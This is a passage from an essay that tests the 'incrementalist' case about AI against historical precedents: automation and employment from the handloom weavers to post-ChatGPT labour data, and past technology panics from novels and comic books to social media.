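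Insurers had responded to electrical fires by writing safety rules, but after NotPetya several refused to pay, arguing that it was an act of war. Merck spent years in court to recover its losses. From 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Such attacks are harder for an insurer to survive than a fire in one shop because a worm may reach all its customers on the same day.

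### What incrementalists can take from the internet

The speed of the internet's adoption supports the incrementalists' case less than they usually claim. The internet spent decades as a research project, but once the public could buy access, it reached half of American homes in about six years, and it was largely a shortage of computers that slowed it. The strongest part of their case is that people's use of the internet kept deepening for years afterwards.

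Choices about the internet were easier to reverse early on. ARPANET's managers replaced a protocol in about two years, but a similar replacement on the modern internet is still unfinished after thirty, and Section 230 has been nearly as durable. People coped with most of these mistakes without reversing them. The policy lesson is to be most careful about choices that others will build on, such as technical standards and legal immunity, even when the technology is small and the choice seems minor.

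The internet is a better precedent for agentic failure than electricity is, but it is still incomplete. It provides mixed evidence about how societies handle harmful software that spreads by itself. Societies learned from each attack, but worse attacks still followed, even though the programs could not change their methods in response to what societies had learned.

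## Past fears that machines would end work

Incrementalists cite the history of automation as a record of failed forecasts. For two centuries people have warned that machines would leave much of the population without work, but lasting mass unemployment has never followed. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen traced this fear back to the mechanical loom and pointed out that by late 2019, after two recent waves of it, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He attributed the fear to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that people permanently lose any task a machine takes over.

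The claim that past machines did not end work is broadly true, but it doesn't show that workers fared well. An economy can avoid mass unemployment while a whole trade falls into poverty or wages barely move for decades.

### The weavers' golden age and its end

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and about 1816. Many objected less to machinery than to employers who used it to evade apprenticeship rules and sell shoddy goods. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government crushed the movement.

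The cotton weavers of Lancashire are a better test of the argument, because historians have figures for their numbers and pay. Spinning was mechanised before weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn created huge demand for hand weavers, and many former spinners took up the loom. After riots in 1779, workers stopped resisting the spinning machines. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought this experience persuaded many economists of the day that machinery would be equally painless in other trades.

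That argument from precedent failed within a generation. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 20 shillings a week, twice as much as a worker in a cotton factory. By 1820 the weaver earned just over 8 shillings, less than the factory worker. Even after adjusting for prices, weavers' wages more than halved. There was little other work in Lancashire, so few left the trade. The number of weavers rose from about 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, and was still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s.

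The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress, which he would have heard about as a member of Parliament, probably influenced him.

The power loom may not have been the only cause of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, far too few to replace 240,000 weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, so many newcomers took it up, and their arrival alone could have pushed wages down. But by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and after that handloom weaving had no chance of recovering.

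Allen (2016) explains in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that the weavers' prosperity helped to bring about their ruin. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, was slow. It passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. Factory owners could still profit from it, partly because weavers' wages had risen so high. Engineers then improved it to about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. An observer in 1805, seeing a slow machine and a trade with record employment and excellent pay, might reasonably have concluded that the weavers were safe.

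### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen found a delay similar to the weavers' across the British economy and named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages grew by 123 percent, faster than the 90 percent growth in output per worker.

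| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in real wages, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's model the new machines increased the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Factory owners saved and invested those profits, and wages began to keep up once there was enough capital to go with the new technology.

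Crafts (2020) disputes much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Using better estimates of national income, he found that output per worker rose by only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 12 percent, so the gap was small. He also objected to how Allen calculated labour's share of national income, which is the average wage divided by the value of what the average worker produces. The wage therefore has to be adjusted for the prices of British products. Allen instead adjusted it for the prices of what workers bought, such as food, and British manufactures were getting cheaper relative to those. With this correction, labour's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had estimated that it fell to 44 percent.

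If Crafts is right, the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will transfer income from workers to the owners of machines. It is also a poor precedent for quick, shared benefits, since by his figures real wages took fifty years to rise by 12 percent. He considers this a good result for the time, because population growth that fast would have lowered wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

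### From the Depression to Frey and Osborne

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which he thought would arise because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He expected the problem to be temporary. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and many people blamed machines. As late as January 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the country had to find jobs faster than invention took them away.

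By 1944 American unemployment was just over 1 percent, although industry had more machines than before. Jobs had been scarce during the Depression because spending was too low, and the war raised it. People who blamed machines were therefore mostly wrong. But the episode is weak support for gradual adaptation, since full employment returned only after the government had taken over much of the economy to fight a world war.

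In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would need less and less human labour, and proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income. Congress set up a national commission on automation that year. Its members reported in 1966 that weak demand, not faster technical progress, had kept unemployment high since the Korean War. They thought technology mainly determined which workers lost their jobs. Unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by 1969.

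The commission's diagnosis supports the incrementalists, but its members thought displaced workers would need help. They recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work. In the mid-1960s, about 3 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work. By the mid-2010s, about 11 percent were. Economists disagree about how much of this increase automation explains.

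In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers had judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. In 2016 three economists writing for the OECD considered the tasks within each job and put the figure at 9 percent. Between 2013 and 2025 American employers added more than 20 million jobs.

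Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become able to do, but many people misread this as a forecast of unemployment. Their ranking of occupations has aged badly. It gave application software developers only about a 4 percent chance of being automated, which put them among the safest workers in the country, but young software developers have since become the main example of people whose jobs AI may be taking. The fear was exaggerated overall and focused on the wrong workers, so a government that had acted on it might have retrained truck drivers as programmers.

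Four false alarms are weak evidence that a fifth will also be false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from few cases, puts the chance that something happens next time at 1/(n + 2) after n cases in which it never happened. For four cases, that is about 17 percent. This figure is only illustrative, because the four cases differ from each other and from AI. The incrementalists' argument is much stronger if they can explain why employment held up and show that the same causes still operate.

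### Why there was still work

The economist David Autor gave the best-known explanation in a 2015 article, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* A job consists of many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. The remaining tasks can become more valuable. A builder with a mechanical digger still has to know where to dig, and that knowledge is worth more because the builder can now move more earth in an hour.

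Narayanan applies this reasoning to AI, with radiology as his main example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody has identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than the sum of its tasks.

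Falling prices can also protect employment. Suppose a machine doubles the output of each worker in an industry and the price of the product halves. If customers then buy more than twice as much, the industry needs more workers. In general, if output per worker rises by a factor of a, prices fall by the same factor, and the price elasticity of demand is ε, employment changes by a factor of a^(ε − 1). When output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41 percent if ε is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if ε is 0.5.

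The economist James Bessen has used changes in demand to explain why employment in an industry often rises for decades under automation and then falls. People who owned only one set of clothes because cloth was expensive bought a second when the price dropped. Once their wardrobes were full, they bought only a little more as prices fell further. Demand for food levelled off much earlier. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000.

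Most people who would once have farmed found work elsewhere, often in new occupations. *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor and three co-authors, compared the job titles that the US Census Bureau had listed in each decade since 1940. It estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles the bureau had added after 1940. It also found that until 1980 much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages, but since then it has mostly been either well-paid professional work or badly paid services. Automation also appears to have reduced the demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before.

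### Telephone operators and bank tellers

National figures cannot show what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found an unusually clear case in the American telephone system, where operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a board. In 1920 AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next twenty years the company installed dial telephones and mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the network.

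In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could compare cities because AT&T converted them one at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change over until March 1939. They used census records for about 2,800 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which had changed over by 1940, and adjusted for differences in population. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, which removed about 2 percent of all jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25.

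Young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as those who had reached it before. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not previously employed any, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these cities had dropped to make room for them. They think employers found new uses for workers who had become available. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those the Depression had hit hard.

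The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow them from one census to the next, because many had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than operators in cities without a changeover. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Government researchers surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that a year later the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, leaving 27 without a job.

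The automation of telephone operators' work is the best evidence the incrementalists have on automation, because it shows a local economy absorbing a sudden loss of jobs. It helped that AT&T automated slowly. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023), inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, and the change took nearly a century to complete. Operators were involved in almost everything else the company did, so it could not replace them without changing the rest of its business. In any given year, most American cities were not losing their operators, so a woman who lost her job could move to one of those cities, and some did.

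Bank tellers became the favourite example of automation that creates jobs. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet there were about 550,000 tellers in 2010, up from about 500,000 in 1980. Bessen explained that the machines let banks run a branch with about a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent between 1988 and 2004. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The expansion also happened because states and Congress had removed limits on where banks could open branches.

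Once customers could bank by phone, however, they had less reason to visit branches, and banks began to close them. By 2023 the United States had only about 350,000 tellers. The cash machine had taken over one task inside the branch, whereas online banking made the branch itself unnecessary for most purposes. Handloom weavers had gone through the same sequence when spinning machines increased demand for their work and power looms then destroyed it. Radiology's growth so far doesn't settle whether it will follow the same pattern.

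### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief wrote that human labour would lose its importance in production just as horses had lost theirs in farming. For most of the first century of industrialisation, demand for horses rose. Railways needed them to carry goods to and from stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then tractors and lorries arrived, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The economy had more hauling to do than ever, but machines did it for less than the cost of a horse's feed. The decline of horses therefore can't be dismissed with the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do.

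In 1821, Ricardo wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

One common reply is based on comparative advantage. Even if AI can do everything better than people, there will not be enough of it to do everything at once, so it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but it guarantees only that people can find work at some wage. If a machine takes h hours to do what a person does in one, and costs c dollars an hour to run, no employer will pay the person more than hc dollars an hour for that work. A machine that costs $4 an hour and works twice as fast as a person caps the wage at $2 an hour. The cap stays high only if computing power remains expensive, perhaps because its other uses are so valuable. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but engines still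 replaced most of them.

A better reply is that people differ from horses in ways that affect the outcome. Horses were useful for little except their strength, and when engines replaced that, they could not learn other kinds of work. People have repeatedly moved into work that the latest machines could not do. They also prefer other people for some services, such as nursing and live music. And they can own shares and vote to tax shareholders, which protects their incomes even if they lose their jobs.

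How well the reply holds up depends on whether AI will be able to do the new jobs too. Earlier machines were narrow, so new tasks went to people almost by default. A laid-off telephone operator could become a typist because a telephone switch could not type. Narayanan expects most future work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and he compares this with the industrial revolution, which also redefined nearly all work. He argues that few tasks are like chess, where more computation keeps producing better play. He thinks that writing leaves little room to exceed the best people, and that missing knowledge holds everyone back in medical research. But an AI system could displace a writer just by being cheaper and as good as an average one.

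### Jobs since ChatGPT

The effects of AI on employment began to show in data in 2025, and the first two major studies disagreed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company, so trouble at particular companies cannot explain it. It appeared mainly where people used AI to do tasks for them, and much less where they used it to help them do the tasks themselves.

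Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to 2024. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. The first version of the study, in spring 2025, ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent. Because the survey covered people who already had jobs, it was poorly suited to finding people employers never hired. The two results are compatible if AI has so far mostly reduced hiring.

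Later American evidence mostly points that way. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labour market, estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019 (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports this caution, because white-collar employment peaked only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganised around it.

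New graduates have felt the change most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI are 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and initially earn 13 percent less, partly because they end up in lower-paying industries. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the job market for computer science graduates is about as hard as in a major recession.

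Pay may be adjusting as well. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, sorted 321 occupations by exposure to AI, using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They estimate that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations has declined by 6.7 percent since 2023, and by more among the lowest paid. They detected no effect on employment, though averages for a whole occupation can hide losses among young workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had instead found that employment fell while pay hardly changed. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, so some of the later slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

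Call centres should be an easy case for automation, since chatbots can answer customers' questions. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an analysis from October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs put worldwide call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In quarterly figures going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight quarters.

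The Philippines, one of the world's main centres for call-centre work, has so far avoided job losses. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok even credits AI with the expansion of offshore call centres, in an interview with Rogelberg in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. The Philippine figure includes other office services, which may partly explain the conflicting evidence. Companies may also be moving some calls to cheaper countries while automating others, as banks once opened branches while installing cash machines. If so, the growth in call-centre jobs could eventually end, as it did for bank tellers.

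Four years after ChatGPT's release, the effect is modest for a technology that so many people use at work, and it does not amount to mass unemployment. In early 2025 it was still defensible to read the data as showing no effect, but it no longer is.

### Who has time to adjust

The harm automation does to workers depends heavily on its speed. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age, so that 2.5 percent of the original workforce retires each year. If employers stop hiring, the occupation can shrink by half in 20 years without anyone losing a job. If it has to shrink by half in five years, only 12.5 percent of the workforce retires in that time, and employers must dismiss another 37.5 percent.

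American white-collar employment has fallen by about 2 percent since April 2023. That is less than a single year's retirements on these assumptions, so an economy can easily manage it without layoffs. But avoiding layoffs this way hurts people trying to enter white-collar work. At AT&T, by contrast, the existing operators suffered, while newcomers found other work because other offices wanted typists. A computer science graduate whom software companies no longer need may find that AI has also reduced hiring in marketing and accounting. Moving from Lawrence to Lowell would not help either, because AI companies release a new model everywhere on the same day.

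Forecasters disagree about how much the change will speed up. The consultancy McKinsey expects the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation removes, but Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Critics of the incrementalist view think even this may be too slow. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, urges the European Union in *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* (2025) to test its welfare systems against a scenario in which AI becomes able to do half of all knowledge work within three to five years. It acknowledged that EU unemployment was then 5.8 percent and falling. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the proposal, which is a form of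 resilience, without accepting the scenario.

Past corrections were slow. Weavers' pay collapsed in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, and wages across the economy did not clearly improve until the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute part of that delay to politics, because fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Workers today can vote, and those in rich countries have unemployment insurance, so governments could respond much sooner. It is uncertain whether they will, since few of the 1966 commission's proposals became law.

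For the people affected, the loss is often permanent even when the economy recovers. In a study of 1980s Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25 percent less than expected six years later. An employer can cancel a software subscription and start hiring again, but that does not restore the years a weaver or switchboard operator has lost. If companies stop training beginners for a decade, they may also find no experienced people left to hire. If somebody pays, money can repair part of the damage, which makes lost wages easier to put right than many other harms.

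These past fears all concerned wages and jobs. The power loom ruined weavers, but it did what its owner wanted, as did the telephone switch and the cash machine. These cases are not evidence about whether people can keep control of a system that pursues its own goals, so failed forecasts of mass unemployment are no reason to dismiss warnings about losing that control.

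## Past fears about novels, comics, television and social media

Many of the false alarms that incrementalists cite were fears that a new medium would corrupt its users, especially children, rather than fears about jobs. Eighteenth-century critics warned of a mania for reading novels, and later critics worried about radio, comic books and television. Most of Thierer's "technopanics" are of this kind.

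*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint about fear of technology among psychologists, argues from such cases that once most people have adopted a technology, the early concerns repeatedly turn out to be overinflated and then inaccurate. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests only that some current concerns about AI may fade, as earlier "panic cycles" over portable cameras and other devices did. This weaker claim is easy to accept, but it does not identify which concerns will fade.

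### What makes an alarm a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" with his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. The book examined the reaction to events over Easter 1964, when young people fought and broke windows in Clacton, an English seaside town. Newspapers described a day of terror, although the damage came to only about £500. Editors, politicians and magistrates then treated two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, as a threat to society. Cohen accepted that the fights had happened but argued that the reaction was out of all proportion to them.

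Calling an alarm a moral panic requires knowing roughly how large the harm is. Cohen could estimate the harm in Clacton by adding up the broken windows. When a technology's effects are still in dispute, calling the alarm a moral panic assumes that the harm is smaller than feared.

### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, explains why these alarms keep returning. She describes a four-stage cycle and names it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

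In the first stage, the public becomes alarmed. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and adults connect it with some trouble they already worry about, such as crime or depression. Many also believe that technology shapes society and that society has little control over it, which makes the threat seem worse. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics.

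Politicians take up the alarm in the second stage. They can present themselves as defenders of children, and it is easier to blame comic books for delinquency than to reduce poverty. But they leave the search for a solution to scientists, who gain funding and prestige from it.

Orben criticises her own profession for starting again from nothing in the third stage. Researchers have no shared theory that would let them apply what they learned about radio to television. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later consider differences in age, content and reasons for use. Researchers were already asking about such differences for films in 1933 and for radio in 1941, but others returned to the crude question when video games and smartphones arrived.

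By the fourth stage, the research has produced too little, too late to guide policy. Then a newer technology appears, the public starts to worry about that instead, and the cycle begins again.

In Orben's account, evidence never settles these disputes. People stop worrying about radio because television has arrived, whether or not anyone has shown that radio is harmless. Familiarity also reduces worry. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Fear of a technology will therefore tend to fade as a new generation grows up with it, even if it does harm, so the fading is poor evidence that the fear was false.

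Incrementalists can use Orben's cycle to explain why alarm about AI was predictable, but Orben wants governments to act early on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and correct their policies. She thinks that somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and that governments which wait for conclusive evidence will find it too entrenched to change. She also considers it extreme to restrict technologies until their makers prove them harmless. Her approach is step-by-step, but it has governments intervene sooner than Thierer would like.

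### Comics and the evidence against them

The campaign against comic books is probably the best example of a false alarm that did damage. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued from his own cases that comics contributed to juvenile delinquency. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings that year. Publishers responded with the Comics Code, a self-censorship code. Much of the industry collapsed, though competition from television also hurt it.

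Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, later went through Wertham's papers. She recalled on Boing Boing (2013) that she had come to look for letters from librarians and had no special interest in Wertham himself. By the end of the first day, she had noticed that his notes did not match his book. He had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other causes of their behaviour, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* For example, he blamed comics for the truancy of a girl he called Dorothy, but did not mention that she belonged to a gang and had run away from home. Tilley also found some evidence that he had left unaltered.

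Even an honest version of Wertham's method could not have shown that comics caused delinquency. He mostly saw children who were already in trouble, and surveys in the 1940s found that more than 90 percent of American children read comics. If comics had no effect, more than 90 percent of delinquents would still have read them. Wertham needed to compare children who read many comics with similar children who read few, and he did not. Senators could have seen this problem in 1954 without access to his files.

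### Stories that grew in the telling

Some of the most popular stories about past panics are exaggerated. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. The media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that almost nobody was fooled, despite the popular story that Americans fled into the streets. Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* recounts how newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, exaggerated the panic.

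A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and 98 percent were listening to something else or to nothing. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that about six million people had heard the play and that at least 1.2 million of them were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited". Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth* points out that these words do not mean panicked, and that by Cantril's figures most listeners were not frightened. His estimate also relied on a survey taken weeks later, after people had read newspaper reports of panic.

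An even more doubtful story about early trains is that a royal medical board in Bavaria warned around 1835 that rail travel would cause a violent madness, *delirium furiosum*, and should be forbidden. Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, notes that the first historian to mention this report was Heinrich von Treitschke, a Prussian who was making fun of southern Germans. Treitschke wrote decades after the supposed warning. According to *When the World Shook*, an anonymous online history, researchers searched the Bavarian archives and found no such document.

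The claim that Victorians expected fast trains to dislodge women's wombs is widely repeated but poorly sourced, according to *When the World Shook*. A similar story, that early cinema audiences ran from a film of an approaching train, is probably false. American University Library's *No, a silent film of a train probably didn’t cause mass hysteria* (2016) notes that nobody has found the news stories or police reports that such a stampede would have produced.

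Victorian newspapers ran alarming stories about madmen who attacked passengers in closed carriages. The historian Amy Milne-Smith treats these stories as a small media panic in *On the trail of madness*. Other fears about railways had a sound basis. Trains killed people from the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. Some passengers who survived crashes without a visible wound had real, lasting symptoms, including weakness and terror. In 1866 the surgeon John Erichsen attributed these symptoms to hidden spinal injuries. Herbert Page, a surgeon employed by a railway company, later attributed them to fright, which is closer to the modern view.

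Research has also found mixed support for fears about novels and television. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, critics said that readers were imitating its hero's suicide, and Leipzig banned the book. The evidence about Goethe's readers is thin, but a 2020 review in the *BMJ* found that suicides rose by about 13 percent after news reports of a celebrity's suicide, so the critics were right that such imitation can happen.

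Television reached American cities at different times, partly because regulators stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952. In 2008, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used these differences to test whether television had harmed children's schooling. They found that an extra year of television before starting school slightly raised later test scores, if it had any effect. In an earlier study, Gentzkow estimated that television accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in American voter turnout since the 1950s. Critics had worried mainly about violence and schoolwork, and television's large effect on politics had attracted much less attention. The fear about schoolwork was false, but economists took half a century to produce good evidence of that.

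### Who predicted catastrophe?

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a *New York Times* conference in December 2024 that people had once expected trains, electricity and much else to end the world. Her claim goes much further than saying that people once worried about railway madness. No engineer or scientist of standing appears to have argued that trains or electric power could wipe out humanity. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared, correctly, that overhead wires would kill people in the street.

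There are a few cases in which people predicted a catastrophe from a technology, and they are more informative than trains.

| Feared catastrophe | Who raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere, 1942 | Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project | Colleagues calculated that the reaction would die out |
| Altered microbes escape from laboratories, 1974 | Leading molecular biologists | They paused some experiments, set safety rules and later relaxed them |
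| Self-copying machines consume the living world, 1986 | Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology | Nobody has built such machines |
| Computers fail when the year 2000 arrives | Programmers, then governments | Organisations repaired their software, and few serious failures followed |
| A particle collider creates a black hole, 2008 | Two men who sued to stop it | Physicists showed that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions harmlessly |

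The year 2000 problem was real, and programmers worked on it for years before the public noticed. But some of the alarm was excessive, since countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. The biologists' case is similarly hard to judge, because they took precautions and then learned that the danger was smaller than they feared.

Qualified people have occasionally warned of a technological catastrophe that did not happen, but too rarely to give a useful error rate. When they did, other experts could usually calculate the risk or reduce it with a known remedy. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think such fears are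 badly mistaken. Experts can be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists, but they are divided over AI, whereas physicists were nearly unanimous about the collider.

Some people accuse AI researchers of having already raised false alarms, and often cite GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back for several months in 2019. OpenAI was worried about misinformation and other misuse, and did not predict that the model would end the world. Some campaigners have since proposed strict controls on models that developers now release routinely, and those proposals look excessive in hindsight. But asking for a precaution against a small risk is not the same as predicting disaster.

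### The dispute over social media

Social media is the hardest case to classify because researchers still disagree about whether the alarm is false. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health that began in the early 2010s. In American government surveys, the share of teenage girls who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to about 29 percent in 2021. Haidt thinks phones deprived children of sleep, attention and time with friends. He wants children to have no smartphones before about 14 and no social media before 16.

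Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of studies had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or only small and mixed ones. Some suggested that teenagers' existing troubles led them to use social media more. She worried that the book would distract people from other causes, such as violence, discrimination and poverty.

Much of the argument is about how strongly teenagers' use of digital technology correlates with their well-being. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. They ran thousands of versions of the analysis so that the result would not depend on one researcher's choices. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, and eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link. *Amy Orben wanted to answer a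 very modern question* repeats the potato comparison in Future, which was an online magazine published by a16z, Andreessen's firm.

The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation r, so 0.4 percent corresponds to an r of about 0.06. Suppose half of teenagers are heavy users and half have low well-being. With an r of 0.06, about 53 percent of heavy users and 47 percent of light users would have low well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and other screens, and boys with girls. Haidt and Twenge found correlations of up to about 0.2 when they looked only at girls and social media. In the same example, a correlation of 0.2 would change the figures to 60 percent of heavy users and 40 percent of light users, a difference that would matter a great deal if social media were the cause.

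Experiments and natural experiments are better at identifying causes. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid some American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A larger experiment before the 2020 election found improvements of 0.06 for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004, and another group of economists used this to estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. However, Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm.

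This evidence does not settle whether social media harms young teenagers. The experiments mostly involved adults, and a person who quits Instagram on their own still has friends who use it. Haidt argues that the main harm comes from a whole generation moving its social life online, which an experiment on individuals would miss. That is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test. The evidence so far supports a small average harm, perhaps a larger one for some girls, but not the claim that social media explains most of the rise in depression. It is too early to call the fear of social media another false alarm.

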